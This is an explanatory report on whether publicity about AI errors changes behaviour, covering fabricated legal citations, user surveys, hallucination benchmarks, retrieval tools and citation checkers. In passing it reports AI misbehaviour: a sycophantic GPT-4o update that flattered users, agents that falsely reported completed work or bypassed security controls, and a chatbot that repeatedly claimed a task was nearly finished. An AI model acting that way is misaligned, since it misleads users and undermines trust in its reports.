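Reducing penalties for lawyers who confess saves courts time and discourages cover-ups like the one in the Avianca case. But it also weakens the deterrent against filing without checking, at least for a lawyer who plans to apologise if anyone notices. Lawyers who read about heavy fines for lying may therefore become more likely to admit their errors without becoming much more likely to check their citations.

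### Why the count can't show that publicity failed

The total of more than 2,000 cases does not show that the publicity failed, because the number of lawyers and litigants using AI has changed since 2023, and so has the share of mistakes that courts catch.

AI use in law has grown rapidly. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) used software that detects AI-written text to check a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The software flagged 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

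The group with the most entries in the database, people without lawyers, has also grown. Shah and Levy found that they brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases, up from about 11% before chatbots. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which analysed about 2.8 million filings, reports almost the same increase. Neither study can prove that AI caused the rise, but the share had hardly changed for two decades before it.

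The figures for AI-written text are rough. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy test Shah and Levy relied on did not include legal documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a detector that flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. After calibrating their method on filings from Charlotin's database, the Stanford researchers estimated that more than a third of the county's complaints in 2026 showed signs of AI drafting, up from almost none in 2022.

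Greater use of AI may not explain the whole rise. American entries involving lawyers rose 90-fold, from four in 2023 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, while the share of complaints flagged as AI-written rose 18-fold. The comparison is loose, because complaints usually cite fewer cases than other court documents, many of the flagged ones came from people without lawyers, and the 2023 figure covers a period before anyone was keeping a list.

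Courts and researchers have become better at finding the errors, too. Charlotin now combines referrals from readers with targeted searches and automated extraction. Such methods can fail without warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that an alert for these decisions on the legal database Westlaw stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording of its notices about fake citations.

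Court decisions also come some time after the behaviour they describe. Castel ruled almost four months after LoDuca had filed the invented cases, and appeals can take much longer. Even if a January news story made lawyers more careful at once, courts would still be ruling on their earlier filings in the summer.

When a lawyer who learned from the publicity asks a chatbot for cases, she looks them up and deletes any that don't exist. No public record shows how often this happens.

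Invented numbers show how much these gaps matter:

| | First year | Third year, errors rarer | Third year, errors as common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Share containing an invented case | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Filings with an invented case | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Share of these that courts notice | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Decisions in the database | 20 | 200 | 200 |

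The database grows tenfold in both versions of the third year. In one, a filing written with AI is only a quarter as likely to contain an invented case as before, and in the other that likelihood hasn't fallen. Someone who sees only the last row can't tell which version they are looking at.

In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to law firms, calculates a rate of one documented hallucination per 41,000 American court cases since January 2023. It divides about 40 million cases by the 955 or so in the database. This is the wrong denominator, because most of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI. Clio also says the true number of hallucinations is almost certainly higher, because some escape notice.

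### Better tools or more careful lawyers

Even a proven fall in errors per filing would not show that publicity had made lawyers more careful, because the AI may have improved. An invented case reaches the court only if the AI produces it and the lawyer misses it. If a chatbot puts an invented case in 20% of drafts and lawyers miss it 10% of the time, 2% of filings will contain one. If a better model does so in 5% of drafts, the figure drops to 0.5%, even if lawyers are as careless as before.

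Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT fabricates legal citations by giving 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had served as its free version. They checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model from mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less well-known ones, so checking a whole document took more work.

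Better models could make lawyers less careful. The lawyer in the earlier example stopped checking after 89 clean answers. With a hallucination rate of 25%, she would almost never see 89 clean answers in a row. At 1.23%, that would happen about one time in three, even though checking would still be barely worthwhile. A lawyer who first tried ChatGPT in 2023 had good reason to believe the news about Avianca, but one who started a year later could easily conclude that the problem had gone away.

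The type of error has changed as well. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. Lawyers may have learned from the Avianca story to check that a case exists but not to read what it says. That would be a real but narrow success for publicity. However, AI tools that search a legal database would produce the same shift without any change in lawyers' habits, because these tools find real cases but may still misdescribe them.

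Researchers could settle much of this by drawing a random sample of court filings from each year since 2020 and looking up every citation. This would give an error rate that doesn't depend on whether a judge or an opponent noticed. The filings from before ChatGPT would show how many mistakes lawyers made without it. Law firms could also compare AI drafts with the documents they filed to see how often lawyers removed an invented case. Researchers could then isolate the effect of publicity by comparing districts where a lawyer had just received a well-reported fine with similar districts where none had.

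Without such data, the court records show only that publicity did not stop all lawyers from making this mistake, and that some repeated it after a judge had told them about it personally. It is unknown whether there would have been 3,000 cases or 20,000 without the Avianca story.

### A publisher's pause

Errors are less well documented outside the courts, but organisations sometimes announce how they will respond to them. In early 2023 the technology news site CNET paused its AI-written articles after errors were found in them. News outlets soon reported that it was preparing to resume.

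Publicity changed practice at CNET, apparently faster than it did among lawyers. Like the women who stopped hormone therapy in 2002, the publisher could act with a single decision, whereas a lawyer has to check each new filing. But a pause doesn't show how well editors will check articles once the tool is back in use. To find out, someone would have to count the errors per article before and after the pause.

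Databases of AI incidents can't easily fill this gap. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three of these databases and classified the reported responses, which range from restricting a system to denying that anything went wrong. They did not verify that organisations did what they announced. Each entry also rests on a single news article, so an entry about a tool being paused usually won't include the date it returns to use.

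## What users say in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews include people who don't appear in court decisions or incident databases, such as private users and those who caught an error in time. Most participants know that chatbots hallucinate, and many kept using one after an error had caused them trouble.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, many of them adapted from reported incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in the answer itself, such as hallucination, but often overlooked failures that arise earlier, such as in how a developer collects its data. Ignorance of hallucination is therefore probably not the main obstacle to changing behaviour for people like these, although many of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's cases had apparently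 not understood the risk.

### Use and trust

Software developers provide the clearest example of use rising while trust falls. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. The figures on use below come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and the others from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. They are percentages of respondents:

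| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used AI tools | 44 | 62 | 79 |
| Trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code | – | 43 | 33 |
| Felt positive about AI tools | over 70 | over 70 | 60 |

In the 2025 survey, 49% of developers who used AI daily trusted it, compared with 30% of those who used it weekly, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). People who trust a tool may use it more, or using it may build trust. Either way, developers' average trust can't have fallen only because they used the tools more and saw more errors. Many of those who took up AI in 2025 may have doubted it from the start.

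The sample may also have changed. Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own channels (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). Developers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the survey, and they probably trust AI more than those who still visit. If more developers made that switch between 2024 and 2025, measured trust would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind.

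The 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses, but its figure for AI use is hard to compare with earlier ones. According to Our World in Data, the question used to be about AI tools in the "development process" and now covers AI tools or agents in any part of the respondent's job. The reported fall in trust is from 2025, and developers have much better models today.

Use has also risen among the general public, but the evidence on attitudes shows lasting scepticism more clearly than falling trust. A September 2026 study by AP-NORC (2026), an American polling centre, found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% of US adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026, while scepticism about AI continued. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. That is well above the 49% who used chatbots in Pew's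 February survey. The level depends a good deal on the question and the sample, but all three sources show use rising.

Landymore (2026) reports in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* that a later Pew poll found American adults had an overwhelmingly negative view of AI despite using it more than ever. But a negative view may have little to do with errors. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people, and 64% agreed that it would undermine people's sense of purpose. Someone who dislikes AI for these reasons may still think its answers are accurate.

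In the same poll, 51% of users also said they felt lazy or were taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time when they used chatbots, and 39% said they were growing too dependent on them for answers. These people were still using chatbots even though they had recognized a problem in their own behaviour.

A Swiss study found that acceptance of AI fell as chatbots spread. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of about 1,500 adults each, one in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and one in the summer of 2023. Respondents judged how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision, such as granting a loan, diagnosing a patient or releasing a prisoner. Across all seven, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share in favour of leaving the decision entirely to humans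 rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it.

Acceptance fell during a wave of publicity, but the news covered AI's abilities as well as its errors, so the surveys can't show that reports of errors caused the fall. The survey questions were also about decisions that organisations make about other people, and a person can object to software deciding who leaves prison and still ask a chatbot how to word a letter.

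### What people did after an error

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, around the start of 2025 about how hallucinations had affected them. Of these users, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss of trust, and 31% reported a significant loss.

The 49% is a share of all the users, not just those who had experienced a hallucination. Of all the users, 68% said they had experienced one, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. If everyone who lost trust was among the 68%, only a quarter of that group kept their trust.

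The true share is probably higher, because some people lost trust while answering the questions. The survey included an example of a hallucination, and a few participants had not known that such errors happen. One of them, who had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts, wrote "Damn, now I have even less trust" and wondered about giving it up altogether. A single example had the effect that Willison expected from the Avianca story, though the responses only show that effect during the survey.

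Fewer people said they had changed their behaviour. Two participants said they had cut back, and some had returned to ordinary web searches. Another had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. Web search is free and familiar, so switching to it is easy. But switching may protect people less from AI errors than it once did, because search engines now show AI-written answers too. AP-NORC found that use of AI-powered search results rose from 7% to 15% between 2024 and 2026.

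*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an interview study by Beacock, Xu and colleagues, found that errors, even costly ones, did little to change how much people used chatbots if they felt that AI had made them more capable. The study included 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025. The main participants, who used a chatbot every day, recorded some of their experiences on video, and researchers then interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours.

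One of them, a business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda, had asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She was angry, but "it wasn't like I'm not going to use it anymore". She credited AI with helping her recognize the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, which mattered much more to her than one ruined evening.

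An American medical student was equally unmoved when a chatbot invented an important figure in investment advice. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. A news story about hallucination would only confirm what he already believes. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people like him weigh what they gain from a chatbot against the harm an error could do, rather than deciding whether to trust it. This is close to Davis's view that usefulness drives use.

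The study is better evidence of whether people keep using chatbots than of how carefully they use them. Rhonda may still ask for presentations but start a day earlier, which would be a sensible response to the failure. A salesman in the study moved to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck. Neither change would reduce total AI use.

Most of the researchers work for Google, mainly at its Jigsaw unit, or for a firm called Gemic, and Google paid for the study. Google sells a chatbot and benefits from the idea that errors matter less than empowerment. But Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains people reported may be illusory or may weaken their skills. They also acknowledge that their sample is not representative and that interviews can't establish causes. People who had seen little benefit from AI, and who might have quit after an error, were unlikely to be daily users in the first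 place.

### Delegating to an agent again

An AI agent's mistake can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer, because the agent carries out tasks on the user's behalf. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints on Reddit into 23 kinds of failure, including ignoring an instruction, reporting work that the agent had not done, and running on without making progress. In the summer of 2026, 73 experienced users each read scenarios about five of these failures. They said whether each failure had happened to them and how willing they would be to delegate to an agent afterwards.

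People who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again, by almost 0.9 points on a five-point scale, than people who thought the failure plausible but had never experienced it. They also considered it less serious and easier to notice. This looks like the opposite of what Dietvorst and colleagues found with forecasting models.

Experience may have taught these users how to cope. Those who had experienced a failure more often proposed clearer instructions or more manual checking, while those who only imagined it more often wanted to restrict what the agent could do. One participant had discarded an agent's unwanted changes and redone the work himself. He now inspects every change before accepting it instead of relying on the agent's summary, but he was still somewhat likely to delegate again. If his account is accurate, the failure changed how he works with the agent without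 reducing his use, so a survey that measured only use would show no effect.

Some failures did put people off. Average willingness to delegate was 2.1 out of 5 when an agent had bypassed security controls, but only five of the 17 people who rated that failure had experienced it.

The comparison also suggests that publicity about agents may deter people who have never had a problem with them more than people who have. However, most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI agents. They also deliberately recruited people who delegate often, so anyone who had given up agents after a bad failure was unlikely to be in the sample.

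The study of daily chatbot users has the same gap. Suppose 1,000 people experience a serious AI error. Afterwards, 300 stop using the tool, 350 keep using it but check its output more, and 350 carry on as before. A later study that recruits only regular users would find half of them checking more, but would miss the 300 people who quit, whose behaviour changed most. To include them, researchers would have to recruit people before the error and keep following them even if they quit.

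### How often people say they check

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of participants said they always check AI output, but other surveys suggest users are less careful. The paper cites a worldwide study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. It also cites an EY survey in which fewer than one in three people regularly checked AI content, including 27% in Germany.

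Part of the disagreement may come from the wording. A person who checks only important answers also relies on some unchecked ones, so she could belong both to KPMG's 66% and to the 51% in the qualitative study who check selectively. Adding the 11% who never check gives 62%, close to KPMG's figure. The German 27% is harder to reconcile with the 38% who always check. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and people reached this way may check more than most or feel more pressure to say they do.

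A quarter of the participants said they decided whether to check based on how serious a mistake would be, in line with the checking formula. One would verify facts for a university essay, while others didn't bother checking general knowledge. Several also said they checked when an answer seemed strange, which is much less reliable because hallucinations usually look plausible.

Even an answer of "always" can't be taken literally, because some participants who said they verified everything also admitted accepting AI summaries uncritically. They may not have thought of a summary as something to check, although it can leave out or distort the most important point. A better question would ask what the person did the last time they used AI for a specific task.

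Survey answers also depend on what people remember. Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent had not met their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the sort being studied, and together they named 14 of the study's 23 types. No one mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. People who say they have never noticed an AI error may therefore have noticed several and forgotten them.

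How often a kind of agent failure came up on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (the rank correlation was 0.03), although no more than 17 people rated each kind. Users who learn about agents from online complaints may therefore prepare for the wrong failures.

### Fear of errors and confidence in checking

*Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (Du, 2026) tested protection motivation theory, which pairs a threat with a remedy, on 432 students in China who had used AI for their studies. The students rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

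The last column below shows how strongly each belief was linked to students' motivation to protect themselves from AI errors, with the other five beliefs held constant. A link of 0.22 means students who scored one standard deviation higher on the belief were, on average, 0.22 standard deviations more motivated.

| Belief | Average agreement | Link with motivation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using wrong AI content could have serious consequences | 3.56 | 0.19 |
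| It could happen to me | 3.48 | 0.17 |
| Checking is effective | 3.71 | 0.24 |
| I am able to check | 3.45 | 0.22 |
| Not checking saves time and effort | 3.82 | −0.21 |
| Checking is slow and inconvenient | 3.69 | −0.18 |

Confidence in checking and fear of errors were linked to motivation about equally strongly. The six links differ too little to be ranked. Students agreed most with the statements about the convenience of not checking and least with those about intending to check, which averaged 3.21.

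Motivation was in turn linked to the intention to check, with a coefficient of 0.52. Multiplying the two coefficients gives a path from confidence to intention of about 0.11 standard deviations (0.22 × 0.52). So even if confidence causes people to check, a modest rise in it would change their intentions only slightly, and their behaviour probably less.

The survey can't show that confidence leads students to check. Students who check often may become confident through practice, and conscientious students may rate every statement in favour of checking more highly. The experiments that Bigsby and Albarracín pooled are a better guide to cause and effect, and they give more support to telling users that checking works than to building their confidence in themselves.

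Confidence can also be misplaced. One of Du's statements was about being able to judge whether AI content is reliable. A student who wrongly believes she can recognize an invented reference by reading it would agree strongly and see little reason to look it up.

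## What happened when the product was changed instead

A student who overrates her ability to recognize an invented reference would be safer with a chatbot that invented fewer of them. Software could also mark doubtful references for her, or look each one up and remove those that don't exist. Makers of chatbots and legal software have tried all three approaches. Making errors rarer helps users even if they have never heard any news about AI, while links and confidence labels help only if users pay attention to them.

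### Making errors rarer

Developers can train a model to leave a question unanswered when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blamed hallucination partly on tests that take nothing off for a wrong answer. Suppose instead that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If a guess has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − k(1 − q)

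so guessing pays only when q is above k / (1 + k). If wrong answers cost nothing, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90%. Training with such a penalty makes a model hold back doubtful answers, provided that it can tell which answers are doubtful.

Current models differ greatly in how often they admit they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge and calculates a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, but its 79% right and roughly 12% wrong answers imply a hallucination rate of about 57%, meaning that when it doesn't know the answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it admits ignorance.

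The cautious models also give fewer right answers. A model with a 4% hallucination rate can be wrong on at most 4% of all questions. Neither Gemini model has one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither can have answered more than about 65% correctly. Someone who switched from Fable to one of them would avoid at least eight wrong answers per hundred questions but lose at least 14 right ones. The switch would be worthwhile for a pharmacist but not for someone settling a bet.

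Developers can also use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the web or a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer based on those passages, usually with links, so it no longer has to depend on what it retained from training.

Search doesn't remove the differences between models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart based on the kinds of questions people put to ChatGPT, compares four models that could all search the web. The figures are percentages, except in the last row:

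| | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-5 thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with at least one major false claim | 20.6 | 22.0 | 11.6 | 4.8 |
| Claims that were false | 12.9 | 12.7 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| Correct claims per answer | 6.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

GPT-5 thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, had about 77% fewer answers with a major false claim than GPT-4o. It also made slightly more correct claims per answer, so the improvement did not come from writing less. With the general warning that Nahar and colleagues tested, people missed about 9% fewer subtle falsehoods. The gap between the two reductions is very large, although they come from different tasks.

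OpenAI measured these rates on its own models, all four of which date from 2024 or 2025. According to *GPT-5.2*, its safety report on a later model, OpenAI uses another language model with web access to find the errors. If that model misses subtle errors, the true rates are higher.

New models aren't always more reliable than the ones they replace. In a 2026 report, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But in another report that year, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. A user who has learned how far to trust one model may therefore have to learn again after an update.

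### Search in legal research tools

After the Avianca case, sellers of legal research software marketed retrieval as a way to prevent invented citations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more often.

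The best tool, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's answered 42% accurately. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers or no answer to more than 60% of the questions. Its hallucination rate looked moderate partly because it answered so few.

A tool that reads real documents can still go wrong in several ways. It may find a real decision that no longer applies. Lexis+ AI described a legal test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It may also misreport what it finds, as when Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Or it may accept a mistake in the question. One question was based on the false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the decision that legalised same-sex marriage, and Ask Practical Law AI answered as if this were true and added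 further errors. The saver who asked about a £25,000 ISA allowance had the same problem.

Newer results are more encouraging but don't cover the same products. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that AI tools equalled or exceeded lawyers' accuracy on 200 legal research questions. The test compared ChatGPT with three legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* says that none of the market leaders took part. In June 2026 UNC Law Library was still citing an error rate of 17% to 33% for tools of this type, although the companies have had two years to improve them.

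More recently, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight systems built from four language models and two search methods. The 317 questions concerned the European Union's data protection law and a national civil code. The best system, which combined GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported or false claim in 20.1% of its answers on data protection and 8.3% of those on civil law. The worst systems did so in nearly half of their answers.

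Only 1.5% of the best system's claims about data protection were unsupported or false, but an average answer contained about 18 claims. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error in 18 claims is 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%, which is close to the measured share of answers with an error, 20.1%. A lawyer who checks such an answer has to find one bad claim among 17 good ones. When the same model searched by meaning instead of by matching words, the share of answers with an error rose to 36.2%. Buyers therefore know little about a product's reliability if they know only which language model it contains.

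Das and colleagues also found that questions like those a legal expert would ask generally led to fewer hallucinations than questions from ordinary citizens. Retrieval may therefore improve answers least for the people who are least able to notice an error.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Makers can also remove a failure by withdrawing the model that causes it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. Users shared screenshots of it praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

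Publicity worked quickly here because it reached a company that could solve the problem with one decision. Users didn't have to learn to discount praise from a chatbot, and few probably would have.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. While training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed this reward had weakened the influence of others that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

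The conflict between correcting a model and pleasing its users returned in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5* lists less hallucination and less sycophancy among the new model's advances. But many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The restored version was the ordinary GPT-4o, not the April update, so these users weren't asking for the worst of the flattery. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

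Users don't defend invented citations as some defend flattery. Although customers are pleased when a company reduces invented citations, some may leave if it reduces flattery. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become safer with respect to flattery.

### Making errors easier to see

Most chatbots now explain their answers, and many add links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both features on 308 Americans. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong on four of them. Its answers came with an explanation, with three links, with both or with neither. The table gives the percentage of participants who agreed with Theta:

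| | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When Theta was right | 67.2 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 79.9 |
| When Theta was wrong | 78.2 | 82.8 | 68.2 | 76.9 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links alone made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But when an answer came with both an explanation and links, as chatbot users usually see it, people agreed with wrong answers almost as much as when they saw the answer alone. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that links make an answer easier to check, while an explanation makes it feel complete without making it easier to judge.

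Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links and ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not explain all of this difference. Even those who clicked were still wrong almost two-thirds of the time, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

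Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave population figures that come to about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Newer models may stop contradicting themselves before they stop making errors, which would make the remaining errors harder to notice.

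A chatbot could also indicate how sure it is. Language models calculate a probability for each possible answer, but users normally see the same assured prose whether that probability is high or low. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations used doubtful wording for low probabilities and confident wording for high ones, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

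Wording that matches the model's confidence is more useful than a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes, because it differs from one answer to the next. But it works only as far as the model's probabilities are accurate. When the model is confidently wrong, such wording would mislead users more. The participants also gave only estimates and didn't have to decide whether to look anything up.

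A chatbot's tone can also influence people. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Half had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had a warm one that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!". A button beside the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' memory.

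The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (95% confidence interval roughly 1.1 to 3.9). Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. The neutral chatbot also scored 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, so the study compared a friendly chatbot with a friendlier one. If the result holds, the warmth that users missed about GPT-4o may have made them easier to mislead.

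Making a check easy didn't get everybody to do it. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. The search button only partly resembles the box of goggles at the racquetball court, because many people didn't use it. They may have thought the bonus of ten pence per question wasn't worth the effort.

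Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict more correct answers either, but consulting other AI tools did. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of the questions themselves, choosing ones on which online sources conflicted. An ordinary search would probably help more with a simple fact such as the ISA limit.

### Automatic citation checkers

Software can check the citations. A citation checker first finds every citation in a draft, including the case name, volume and page number. It looks each one up in a database of court decisions and flags any it can't find. It then compares the case name in the draft with the one in the database, because a chatbot sometimes attaches an invented name to the volume and page number of a real but unrelated case. A more advanced checker opens the decision, searches for the quoted words and compares what the court wrote with what the draft claims.

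Free tools mostly check only whether a cited case exists. CourtListener, a public collection of American court decisions, lets anyone look up a citation, and developers can use the same service to check a whole document against more than 18 million citations. Hicks, who works for the non-profit that runs CourtListener, points out that it doesn't show whether a real case supports the argument, whether a later court has overturned that case, or whether an AI-written brief has left out the client's best argument.

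Liu and colleagues tested more advanced checkers on 1,300 passages, most of them from real legal briefs into which they had inserted errors. GPT-5, working step by step with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors. Without that access, it found 58.2%. With access, it found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Public databases often lack the official page numbers that commercial ones include.

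However, only 40.8% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an error. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent running the model Opus 4.8, was right in 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors.

False alarms would make up a larger share of alarms in ordinary use, where fewer citations are wrong than in the test, which had errors in about a quarter of them. Suppose a law firm checks 1,000 citations, of which 20 are wrong. If Claude Code performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 13 of the wrong citations and 63 of the correct ones, so only about one alarm in six would be real. Checking only the 76 flagged citations would be much less work than checking all 1,000, but it would miss about seven wrong ones. Staff who find about five false alarms for each real one may also start to ignore the alarms, as users did with browser warnings.

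Some false alarms come from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models, treated 65.9% of them as invented. GPT-5 did so for only 25.0%, because it usually searched elsewhere first. In Canada, where a free database covers nearly all recent decisions, a failed lookup is much better evidence that a case doesn't exist.

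The checker was also limited to 30 steps for each passage, and more than a third of the misses that Liu and colleagues examined occurred because it ran out. The passages were short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief in their collection had more than 1,000. But the checker did find more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made before chatbots existed.

Software can also stop an invented citation before it reaches the draft. Hicks describes a free connector that lets several popular AI assistants look up real cases on CourtListener while they work, instead of inventing them.

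Legal publishers have also had to protect their own databases. When Judge Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his Avianca ruling, Westlaw and Lexis imported its full text and turned its references into links. Within days they had replaced the text with an image that had no links and couldn't be searched. Both now put a notice on decisions that discuss invented cases and try to avoid linking to the invented cases themselves. UNC Law Library reports that by June 2026 only one other court had cited that invented opinion, in a ruling about a lawyer's misconduct. These measures don't depend on lawyers being careful, but the single citation doesn't show how many there would have been without them.

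### How browsers made encryption the default

Browser makers had earlier moved from warning users about insecure connections to making secure ones normal. Even after Google redesigned its warning, 38% of users went on to the site. An encrypted connection protects even people who have never thought about encryption. By Google's count, Chrome loaded 30% to 45% of pages over encrypted connections in 2015 and 95% to 99% by about 2020.

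Much of the work fell to website owners. In 2015 the non-profit service Let's Encrypt began giving away the certificates that sites need for encryption, and its software could renew them automatically. In 2018 Chrome started labelling every unencrypted site "Not secure". Visitors may have ignored the label, but it embarrassed owners, who could remove it by making one lasting change. Browsers later began trying the encrypted version of a site first, without asking the user. In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome would start asking users for permission a year later before opening a public site that lacked encryption.

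Looking up whether a case exists could become a default in the same way. A drafting program could check every citation with almost no extra work and refuse to produce a final document until someone had dealt with those it couldn't find. Whether a case supports an argument can't be tested so quickly. Encryption has a similar limit, since a fraudster's website can have a secure connection. A lawyer who sees that every citation has passed the lookup may assume that somebody has also confirmed what the cases say.

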